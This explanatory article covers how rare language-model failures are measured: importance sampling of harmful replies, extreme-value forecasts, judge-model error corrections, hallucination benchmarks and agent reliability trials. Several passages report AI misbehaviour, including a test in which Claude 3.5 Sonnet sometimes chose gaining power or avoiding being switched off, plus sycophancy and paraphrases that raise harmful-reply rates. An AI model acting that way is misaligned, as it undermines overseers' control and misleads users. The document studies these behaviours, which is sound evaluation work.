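| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The percentages are shares of requests that drew at least one harmful reply, so the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B does not mean that it complied in 74% of runs. A request that draws a harmful reply once in 10,000 runs on average has a 63% chance of counting towards the right-hand column. The column shows that a refusal in one run seldom means the model will always refuse. The order of the models also changes with the number of runs. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when each request had few runs, but to more after 1,000.

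With importance sampling, 1,000 runs per request generally gave estimates close to those from 10,000 direct runs. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and that 500 can be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But their comparison excluded every request that produced no harmful output in 10,000 direct runs. Some of their estimates, including one of five in a trillion, are far too low for the comparison to check. Even the direct estimates are rough for rare failures. Ten failures in 10,000 runs give a rate of 0.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

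Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to get round refusals. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst paraphrase. For Llama-3.1-8B, the worst paraphrase of the same request raised the estimate from about one in eight million to 28%. Taking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates exaggerates such gaps, but random error is unlikely to explain gaps this large. If people used the original and its 25 paraphrases equally often, the worst paraphrase alone would bring Phi-4's average probability to at least 0.7%, thousands of times the estimate for the original. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to other wordings of the same request.

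None of these figures is a default failure rate, because the requests are plainly harmful. In a smaller test closer to ordinary use, Angell and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for hallucination and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy). They asked each model 20 harmless but leading questions per behavior, such as one about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which does not exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling for every number of runs. It helped most with sycophancy, which was much rarer than hallucination on these questions.

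This result supports the method but does not give a failure rate for ordinary questions. Angell and colleagues chose prompts that cause failures fairly often because they needed direct estimates to check the method against, and they expected typical safe prompts to fail too rarely to provide them. They also tested only single replies from models that do not reason before answering. The method requires the model's weights, so outsiders cannot apply it to most commercial products.

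### Later tests of the estimates

Liu and colleagues developed an alternative method that needs no altered copy. The original model starts many outputs at once and pauses at set points. At each pause, software groups the unfinished outputs by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies some outputs in groups that have few and drops some from crowded groups, adjusting the outputs' statistical weights so that each group keeps the same total probability. More of the computing then goes to continuations that may fail.

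They compared the methods on three types of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 runs per estimate and 10,000 direct runs as the reference. On average over five repetitions, Angell and colleagues' method was off by 31%, 44% and 129% for the three types, and the best version of the new method was off by 14%, 16% and 26%. Errors of this size matter little for telling whether a failure occurs once in a thousand runs or once in a million, but they matter more for comparing two similar models.

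Another of their tests used the innocent opening of a children's story, in which a girl finds an old cabinet. A tiny model continued it in a toxic way about 1.24 times in 100,000. This rate is based on only 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576 direct runs, so its standard error is about 28%. Liu and colleagues report average errors, relative to this rate, as low as 1% for their own method and 35% for Angell and colleagues' method, but the rate is too uncertain to support that contrast.

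Across repetitions of 14,336 runs each, estimates from Angell and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000. Direct sampling with the same number of runs would have a standard deviation of about 2.9, so the altered copy brought no gain in precision here. The best version of the new method had a standard deviation of 2.0, about what direct sampling would achieve with twice as many runs. Evidently, not every prompt will give a saving of 10 to 20 times.

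The rule for what counts as a failure can also change after a test. When Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the same outputs, Angell and colleagues' method underestimated the new rate by 58%, because its copy had produced the most toxic stories and few milder ones. The best versions of the new method were off by 1% to 2%.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrow a technique from physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. Their software repeatedly cuts a finished output at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the result so that successive outputs move towards the rare kind. They tested it by estimating how often a tiny story model writes text that is very hard to read, which is a convenient test case but not a safety failure.

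### Searching over prompts

All these methods fix the prompt and let sampling vary. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) had earlier varied the prompt instead, using small models with greedy decoding. They estimated how often a prompt drawn from a precisely defined population would lead to one particular rare token. They compared searching for prompts that produce the token with extrapolating from the scores the model gives on typical prompts. The search gave better estimates, and both methods beat direct sampling.

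*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) revisited this problem for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no prompt that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities to adjust their estimates before scoring them, but a tester would not have those probabilities in practice. The strongest form of extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, because it treated parts of the model's activations as independent when they were not. Parulekar and Liu's own method had less bias. They argue that overestimates may still be preferable where missing a real danger is much worse than a false alarm.

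*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that needs only a model's replies, so it could be used on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The paper estimates how often a prompt causes an excessively long output from these two models. The method works in stages. If 10% of prompts produce more than 500 tokens, 10% of those produce more than 2,000, and 10% of those produce more than 8,000 (invented figures), the probability of exceeding 8,000 is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. At each stage, the software makes small changes to prompts that passed the last threshold to find ones that pass the next, so it never has to find a one-in-a-thousand prompt from scratch.

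The weakness of Eshra and colleagues' method is that its prompts do not resemble what people type. They generate the prompts by picking random points in another model's internal map of tokens and taking the nearest tokens. This gives a well-defined population of prompts, but they state that their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment. OpenAI's simulations of real traffic use more realistic prompts but, as Eshra and colleagues note, become less precise when failures are very rare.

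### Forecasting from the worst prompts in a test

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study from Anthropic by a different team from the one behind the SSH case, use a small test to forecast how bad the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be. A test with no failures can still contain useful information, because some prompts came closer to failing than others. Jones and colleagues give each prompt a score

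ψ = −ln(−ln p(x))

which rises with the failure probability p(x). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for high scores

ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. The highest score to expect among n prompts is the one for which S(ψ) equals 1/n.

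Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, the highest failure probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶ (invented figures). One prompt in 100 reaches 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 reaches 10⁻⁴, so when the number of prompts rises tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. A line through these two points continues the pattern:

| Number of prompts | Highest failure probability to expect |
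|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.7% |

This forecast is for the single worst prompt, not the average over all prompts. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of n prompts fails, 1 − Π(1 − p(xᵢ)), which can be high even if every p(xᵢ) is low.

Their main test covered requests for information on 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. Sampling enough outputs to measure every p(x) would have taken a great deal of computation, so they mostly calculated the probability that the model would write one specific harmful sentence, or a key word in it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes of test and deployment, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten,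 or a factor of about 50. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of more than 3,000 on average.

Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

In a second test, which involved no harmful requests, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 standing instructions of the kind that companies write for assistants in sales, medicine and other fields. Under these instructions, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet two-option questions in which one option was something such as gaining power or avoiding being switched off. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option under any instruction were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was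 14 points when no instruction in the small test had pushed the probability above 50%, which is when forecasting matters most. Answers to two-option questions are also weak evidence of how an agent would act.

The forecasts assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same population. Users may find new uses for a product or change their prompts in response to its replies, and the study did not test such changes. The largest deployments it covered were about 1,000 times the size of the test, while a large service handles billions of prompts.

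*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that a forecast can fail even when the test and deployment prompts are drawn from the same population. In one experiment, 0.32% of prompts were of an especially dangerous kind. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The line fitted to a test without any dangerous prompts describes only the common ones and can be far too low for the rare ones. The forecast also fails if the line bends beyond the range of the test. By contrast, random error in a fit to ten scores tends to make forecasts too high, which may help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

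Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real user prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. This is a serious problem for the method, though toxic prompts are not typical of all prompts and the first word of a reply is a narrow measure.

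Angell and colleagues report more accurate forecasts using their own estimates of p(x). But they randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases to the test and the rest to the simulated deployment. Each request had 25 paraphrases, so nearly every request in the deployment would also have had a paraphrase in the test. The result therefore does not show how well the method would forecast failures on new subjects.

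One advantage of forecasting over importance sampling is that it doesn't require testers to cause many severe failures deliberately. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that doing so may be dangerous, even during a test. This matters more for an agent with access to real systems than for a model that only writes text.

### When the judge errs more often than the model

All estimates that rely on a judge model assume that it can recognise failures. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.01% and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of good outputs. A million outputs then contain 100 failures, and the judge wrongly flags about 1,000 good outputs. Even if it catches every failure, about 1,000 of its 1,100 flags, or nine in ten, are false. The measured rate is 0.11%, eleven times the true rate. More runs would reduce the random error in this estimate but would not bring it closer to 0.01%.

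Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For failures, it is

r = (f − a)/(s − a)

where r is the true failure rate, f is the share of outputs that the judge flags, s is the share of failures that it flags and a is the share of good outputs that it flags. Testers estimate s and a by having people label a sample of outputs. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with an error-prone judge and a very large test, about 200 labelled outputs are enough to give a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide.

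That may be precise enough for a failure rate of 30%, but it is far too imprecise for one of 0.01%. In the example above, the formula gives the right answer if the tester estimates a at exactly 0.1%. An estimate of 0.09% doubles the corrected rate to 0.02%, and an estimate of 0.11% reduces it to zero. Reducing the standard error of a to 0.001 percentage points, a tenth of the true failure rate, would require people to label about ten million good outputs. Having them check the 1,100 flagged outputs is much easier and removes the false flags, but it does not find failures that the judge missed.

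Missed failures can be just as misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) estimates that a judge for agents that carry out transactions in a live product caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, and no correction can recover a failure rate from zero flags. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns against using the correction indiscriminately. The correction's margin of error roughly doubles each time the difference between s and a halves.

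Importance sampling does not solve this problem, because it estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's outputs, including false flags. In the three-output example, a safe reply has a weight of 2, so one false flag in 100 runs would add 2 percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.01%. An estimate of five in a trillion is therefore believable only if the judge almost never mistakes a refusal for a harmful reply.

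The same concern applies to Angell and colleagues' 10,000 runs per request. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe output in 10,000 would make 63% of requests appear to produce a harmful reply, even if the model always refused. Only 17.9% of requests had a flagged reply from Olmo-3-7B, which suggests that their judge was more accurate than this. If its false flags were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 outputs. Errors at that rate could not account for most of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, unless the judge erred much more often on Llama's replies than on Olmo's.

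## Tests of factual answers

Every question in a factual benchmark comes with a reference answer written in advance, which makes the judge model's task easier. The judge compares the tested model's answer with the reference and marks the tested model's answer as correct, wrong, partly correct or an abstention. The failure rate is the number of wrong answers divided by a denominator that the tester chooses, and this choice can change the rate severalfold.

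Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 10 wrongly, and says "I don't know" to the other 30. An update then teaches it the answers to 20 of those 30 and changes nothing else.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 10/100 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% |
| questions the model attempted | 10/70 = 14.3% | 10/90 = 11.1% |
| questions it did not answer correctly | 10/40 = 25% | 10/20 = 50% |

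The update only helps users, since the model knows more and makes no new mistakes. Yet the rate in the last row doubles, because its denominator no longer includes the questions the model learned to answer.

Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the share of attempted questions that the model answered falsely, since the model has already attempted this one. A company that passes every customer's question to the model may prefer the share of all questions, which gives the number of false answers to expect per 100 questions. The last row covers only the questions the model failed to answer correctly and gives the share on which it stated something false instead of abstaining, so it is not the chance that an answer is false. A model that said "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of 0%, while a model that got 99 of 100 questions right and the last one wrong would have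 a rate of 100%.

### AA-Omniscience

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced a test of models' factual knowledge and their ability to recognise gaps in it. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The company launched version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, in October 2026.

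According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model answers each question once, without web search or other tools. The temperature is 0 for models that do not reason before answering and 0.6 for those that do, unless the developer recommends another setting. A single run per question cannot show whether a failure is random or systematic.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page defines the hallucination rate, shown in the last row of the table above, as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not fully correct, including abstentions. The page also gives a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

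In late 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum setting had the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium setting had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, gives the rate as 4.2% "on factual questions", but Artificial Analysis defines it as a share of only the questions that Carbon did not answer correctly.

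The published scores are enough to estimate the other rates. Fable's net score is 12 points below its accuracy, so it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. It failed to answer 21% of questions correctly, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. According to Voss, Carbon answered at least 45% of questions correctly. Three settings of Fable took the top places with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so Carbon's net score was at most 64, which limits its accuracy to about 66%.

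| | Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 79% | 45–66% |
| Wrong, of all questions | about 12% | 1.4–2.3% |
| Wrong, of attempted questions (ignoring partly correct answers) | about 13% | 2–5% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | about 57% | 4.2% |

Carbon gives far fewer false answers, but Fable gives more correct ones. On these figures, Carbon is the better choice only if the harm from one false answer outweighs the benefit of several correct ones. The threshold is between 1.2 and 3.5 correct answers, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy.

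The 4.2% is also less precise than it looks, because it comes from roughly 40 to 70 wrong answers and so has a standard error of about half a percentage point. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has a rate of 4%, and the test is too small to show which model's rate is lower.

The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to a very small model, LFM3-1.7B. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, in first place with 1%. Models of this size store few facts and would not know most of the answers on the test, so they probably got these rates by declining to answer most of those questions.

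There is little sign that training on leaked questions inflated the scores. Some questions are public and others private, and across 86 models the average net score differed by only 0.2 points between the two groups. A more serious limitation is that the test is unlike ordinary use. People often use models that can search the web. Readers can also give less weight to an answer such as "I think it was 1987, but I'm not sure", whereas a test that treats every answer as either attempted or not gives no credit for that doubt.

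### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations where the user wants detailed answers with sources. It has 950 starting questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court would admit testimony that, the night before the crime, the defendant spoke of leaving to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Half of the research questions come from papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the rest from papers with more than 1,000.

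After each of the first two answers, another language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question. Each question includes an instruction for the model under test to cite sources for its factual claims.

Software then splits the answers into single claims. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, searches for the cited source and reads the full text where it can. It then checks whether the source exists as described and supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. For programming, the judge looks for packages, functions and arguments that do not exist, and one such error makes the whole response a failure. The overall average therefore combines the share of failed responses in programming with the share of failed claims elsewhere.

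Fan and colleagues kept costs down by using 100 starting questions in each of the three fields other than programming, and checking up to five claims per answer. Their results, from February 2026, include these:

| Field | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking, with web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with web search | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% | 46.0% |
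| Research | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% | 84.1% |
| Medical | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% | 85.9% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% | 31.7% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% | 61.9% |

GPT-5.2 thinking did best of the 15 models and settings without web search, and the small GPT-5-nano did worst, at 85.1%. Web search lowered both averages by a lot, though GPT-5.2's legal rate and Opus's programming rate rose slightly.

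Search greatly reduced invented or incorrect references. On research questions without search, 28.1% of GPT-5.2's claims cited a source that did not exist or had the wrong details, and 73.8% went beyond what the source supported. With search, these figures fell to 6.4% and 51.6%. For Opus, the first fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and the second from 83.9% to 29.5%. In Fan and colleagues' example of an unsupported claim, the model cited a real paper correctly but wrote that the question set SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, although the paper restricts it to questions whose answers do not change over time.

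Opus's advantage with search may come partly from its choice of sources. It cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which cited research papers more often. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. A model that cites sources that are easier to open will pass more checks, even if a specialist would prefer the papers.

The failure rate generally rose over the three turns in the fields that required citations, and 3–20% of the faulty references in first answers reappeared later. Fan and colleagues interpret this as models building on their own mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues also found with running totals. In programming, the rate fell from turn to turn, probably because conversations that began with a request to build something narrowed to fixing one function.

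Turning on thinking at low effort cut GPT-5.2's failure rate on legal questions from 46.4% to 28.8%. The rate rose to 33.5% at medium effort and fell to 25.7% at high effort. Models that reason for longer also tend to write more detailed answers with more references, which gives them more chances to be wrong. Changing the temperature made little difference, which suggests that most of these failures do not come from occasionally sampling an unlikely token.

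The judge is less reliable at checking whether a source supports a claim, which is the check that produces most of the failures. Two postgraduate students labelled about 120 claims by hand. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of decisions about whether the reference was right, but on only 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. If every disagreement were a supported claim that the judge marked as unsupported, Opus's true rate of unsupported claims would be about 17%, not the measured 29.5%. If the disagreements were mostly failures that the judge missed, the true rate would be higher than 29.5%. The students labelled only ten answers, all to research questions, so the judge's accuracy in law and medicine is unknown.

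### Why the two benchmarks disagree

Fable's estimated 57% on AA-Omniscience is not comparable to Opus 4.5's 60% on HalluHard. HalluHard divides by the claims a model makes, so the nearest equivalent is the share of attempted questions that a model got wrong, which is 13% for Fable and 2–5% for Carbon.

Much of the remaining gap comes from how the two tests define failure. AA-Omniscience marks an answer wrong if it is false. HalluHard also counts a true claim as a failure if the cited source does not support it, so a correct statement about cancer drugs that cites the wrong guideline is a hallucination. The HalluHard rates therefore overstate how often models say something untrue, by an amount that Fan and colleagues did not measure. People who have to rely on the citations, such as lawyers, may still prefer the stricter rule.

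Fan and colleagues also tested the models on 350 short questions, and the models abstained much more often than in the long conversations. A model can avoid any penalty on a short question by abstaining, but in a long answer it has to include or omit each detail. The models abstained more often on invented artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave enough of a trace in the training text to prompt a guess, while invented ones leave none.

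Long answers also contain many claims. The ten answers that the students checked had about 12 each. At Opus's failure rate of 29.6% on research questions with search, an answer of that length would average three to four failed claims. A reader would therefore find a bad source in almost every answer, even though about 70% of the claims were right.

Finally, Fan and colleagues tested models from 2025, while Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon appeared in late 2026. Separating the effect of model age from the other causes would require running the same model on both benchmarks.

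### When developers choose the prompts

Developers publish their own factual error rates, which can rise or fall depending on the prompts they choose. LongFact asks for long answers on subjects that the web covers well. Fan and colleagues cite OpenAI's result that GPT-5 models can reach a hallucination rate of around 1% on it, even without browsing. On HalluHard, models of the same family had average failure rates of 65% to 85%. SimpleQA, a set of short questions from 2024, now leaves almost no room for improvement for models that can search. GPT-5 thinking scored 95.1% on it with web search, and about 3% of the questions are faulty.

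Other tests use prompts chosen because a model has already failed on them. OpenAI has an internal test made from de-identified ChatGPT prompts that previously caused hallucinations. An OpenAI employee has said that results on this test improved substantially from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Tests like this focus on problems users have actually had, and they produce many failures per run. But their failure rates will be much higher than the default failure rate, and they can make a new model look better than it is.

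In an invented example, 90% of users' prompts have a failure probability of 1% and the other 10% have a failure probability of 20%. The default failure rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

Suppose the developer runs every prompt once and keeps those that fail. The difficult prompts were only a tenth of the total, but they now make up 2.0/2.9, or 69%, of the collection. If the developer runs the same model on the collection again, the failure rate is

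0.31 × 1% + 0.69 × 20% = 14.1%

This is nearly five times the default failure rate, though neither the model nor any prompt has changed. It is also far below 100%, even though the model failed on every prompt the first time, because many of those failures were random and don't recur when the model tries again. A developer who compared a new model only with the original failures would mistake this drop for progress, so the developer needs to rerun the old model too.

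Rerunning the old model does not remove the whole bias. A new model could have the same default failure rate of 2.9% but fail on prompts unrelated to those the old model fails on. It would then fail in about 2.9% of runs on the collection, against 14.1% for the old model. The developer could announce that factual errors had fallen by four-fifths, while users would see as many as before. Two models from one company probably fail on many of the same prompts, which makes the effect smaller. A fairer test would use prompts chosen by subject or difficulty before either model had answered them, or include prompts on which either model had failed.

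A relative improvement on selected prompts is therefore weak evidence of the same improvement in ordinary use. To estimate a default failure rate from the result, a developer would have to weight each prompt by how often users send it, as Kim and colleagues did for their mathematics problems.

### How quickly the figures go out of date

When AA-Omniscience began in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models had net scores only slightly above 0, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than wrong ones. In spring 2026, the highest accuracy on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 57%, from GPT-5.5, and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, from Grok 4.20. By late 2026, these records were 79% and 4%.

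The change to version 1.1 makes the progress in accuracy look smaller than it was, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. The change should affect the hallucination rate less, because removing a question that a model answers correctly changes neither the number of wrong answers nor the rate's denominator. However, different models set these records, so they do not show that a typical model improved as much.

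In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tracked many kinds of weakness over time. They repeated the original tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend line to each effect and compared the effect's size in September 2026 with its size in the original paper.

| Verdict | Findings | Examples |
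|---|---|---|
| Expired (a fifth of the original effect or less) | 22 (44%) | miscounting letters, inventing references, overlooking facts in the middle of long texts |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | inventing names of software packages, hallucinating in niche subjects |
| Persists | 8 (16%) | mostly matters of preference and judgement |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | judge models favouring their own output, uneven choice of "random" numbers, praise that follows the user's preference |

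The largest change is in how often models invent references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which rarely invented a reference, though some other models still invent them. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets Queen and Zou's results as showing that the best current models invent no references or almost none.

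An effect labeled "expired" can still occur. The finding about references would have counted as expired even if 11% of references were still invented, a fifth of the original 55%. The label also describes the trend across models, so an effect can remain strong in some of them.

News coverage has made the decline sound faster than it was. Gubailovsky (2026), in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report on the study, says weaknesses disappeared after 16 months on average. That average can cover only the weaknesses that disappeared, and according to the same report, about 60% of all weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication. Their duration varied widely, from a month and a half for overlong reasoning about simple arithmetic to more than three years for one racial stereotype.

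Repeating famous tests may also exaggerate the improvement. Once a failure such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry" becomes widely known, developers can train models to avoid it, and the examples and their answers spread across the web. A model may then pass the published test and still fail on a less familiar case. This is less of a problem for tests that ask for references, because the model has to name real works on whatever subject the prompt sets and can't pass by memorising one answer.

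If judge models increasingly favour their own output, as one of the strengthened findings suggests, they may be poor graders of models from their own family in factual tests. HalluHard used GPT-5-mini to grade GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, among others. The bias may be slight in such tests, because checking a claim against a source depends less on taste than choosing the better of two essays does, but Fan and colleagues' comparison with human labels was too small to rule out a bias.

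Published research lags behind these changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared. That is about as long as the average expired weakness lasted. In 2026, 69% of the publications tested models that were at least a year old. Turner cites an April 2026 article that drew conclusions about generative AI in general from GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

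Errors from older models can still circulate after newer models have stopped making them. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and estimated that 146,932 invented references entered the literature in 2025. Moderators of preprint sites and journals caught only a fraction of them. The estimate is compatible with Queen and Zou's results, because authors in 2025 used earlier models and not always the best ones. It cannot show how often the models failed, because nobody knows how many references they wrote that year or how many invented ones authors removed before submitting.

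## Trials of agents on ordinary tasks

An agent acts on its own mistakes, so testers have to check what it did as well as what it wrote. They give the agent a task and some tools, let it work until it finishes or runs out of time, and compare the result with a target. In the airline part of τ-bench, a widely used test, a language model plays a customer who wants to change or cancel a booking. The agent talks to the customer, looks up records and edits a simulated reservation database. It succeeds only if the database ends in the expected state. GAIA, another common test, consists of questions that require web browsing, calculation or reading files, and the agent's short final answer must match a reference.

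The same model can fail more or less often depending on the agent's scaffold, the software that runs the model's commands and passes back the results. The target can also be wrong. According to Rabanser and colleagues, other researchers found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. If the target for a refund is wrong, an agent that pays the right amount will fail every time, and this will look like a systematic failure of the agent.

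### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs. For an average task, pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. With p(x) as the failure probability of task x,

pass@k = average of 1 − p(x)ᵏ

pass^k = average of (1 − p(x))ᵏ

With k = 1, both equal the ordinary success rate. They separate as k grows, by an amount that depends on whether failures are random or systematic. Both agents in this table succeed in 90% of single runs:

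| How often the agent succeeds | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time on every task | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Always on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% |

A programmer whose automatic tests can pick out a working version may care most about pass@k, provided the failed attempts do no damage. An airline that wants eight customers with the same request to get the same correct treatment needs a high pass^k. The first agent has only a 43% chance of serving all eight correctly, but it still serves most customers correctly, because each one faces a 10% risk of failure.

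Squaring an agent's success rate over a few runs gives an estimate of pass^2 that is too high on average. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, squaring 80% gives 64%. A better estimate is the share of pairs of runs in which both succeed, which is 6 of 10, or 60%. Estimating pass^8 from five runs requires an assumption about how three more would have gone.

### What five runs of each task showed

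Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They ran each of 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 airline tasks without known errors five times. They set the temperature to zero where they could, so the remaining variation in those models came from sources such as rounding. Reasoning models don't let users set a temperature, so the researchers ran them with their default settings. Differences in consistency between reasoning models and the others therefore partly reflect the settings. The researchers also warn that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the temperature that gives the best accuracy.

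They divide reliability into four dimensions, with twelve measures in all:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- Robustness is whether accuracy holds up when tools fail, data formats change or the user words the request differently.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are.

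The score for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of (2s − 1)², where s is the agent's success rate on a task, so an agent gets full marks for a task it always fails. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the least accurate agent succeeded 16.7% of the time but scored 0.80, while an agent with 50.3% accuracy had the lowest score, 0.55.

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if one differs and 0.04 if two differ. No task can score 0, because that would require 2.5 successes. An agent that succeeds half the time at random will average 0.2. An earlier version of the formula erred in the opposite direction, giving 0 to every task on which the runs disagreed at all, until four readers independently reported the mistake.

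The score becomes easier to interpret when combined with accuracy. If A is accuracy and C is the consistency score after correcting for the small number of runs, then

pass^2 = A − (1 − C)/4

because (2s − 1)² equals 4s² − 4s + 1 and the average of s² is pass^2. If the tracker's accuracy and consistency figures describe the same runs, they imply these estimates:

| Accuracy | Consistency score | Both of two runs succeed | At least one of two succeeds | A second run fails after a first failure |
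|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% (the highest) | 0.85 | 75% | 85% | 77% |
| 50.3% | 0.55 | 36% | 64% | 72% |
| 16.7% (the lowest) | 0.80 | 10% | 23% | 92% |

For all 15 agents, the last figure lies between 69% and 92%. Most failures in this study therefore recurred, and retrying would have succeeded for at most about three in ten failed runs. This is hard to reconcile with the tracker's summary that agents "still fail unpredictably in practice", if that means that the same agent fails a task on one run and passes it on the next. Temperature zero probably made failures more repeatable, as would any wrong reference answers left in GAIA.

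The agents usually chose a similar mix of actions in each run but varied the order. On the tracker, similarity ranges from 0.77 to 0.90 for the mix and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the sequence. Some gap is expected, since a change in the mix also changes the sequence. Whether an agent checks the fare or the seat first may not matter to a user, but it matters to an auditor who has to reconstruct why the agent issued a refund.

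### Rewording, faults and confidence

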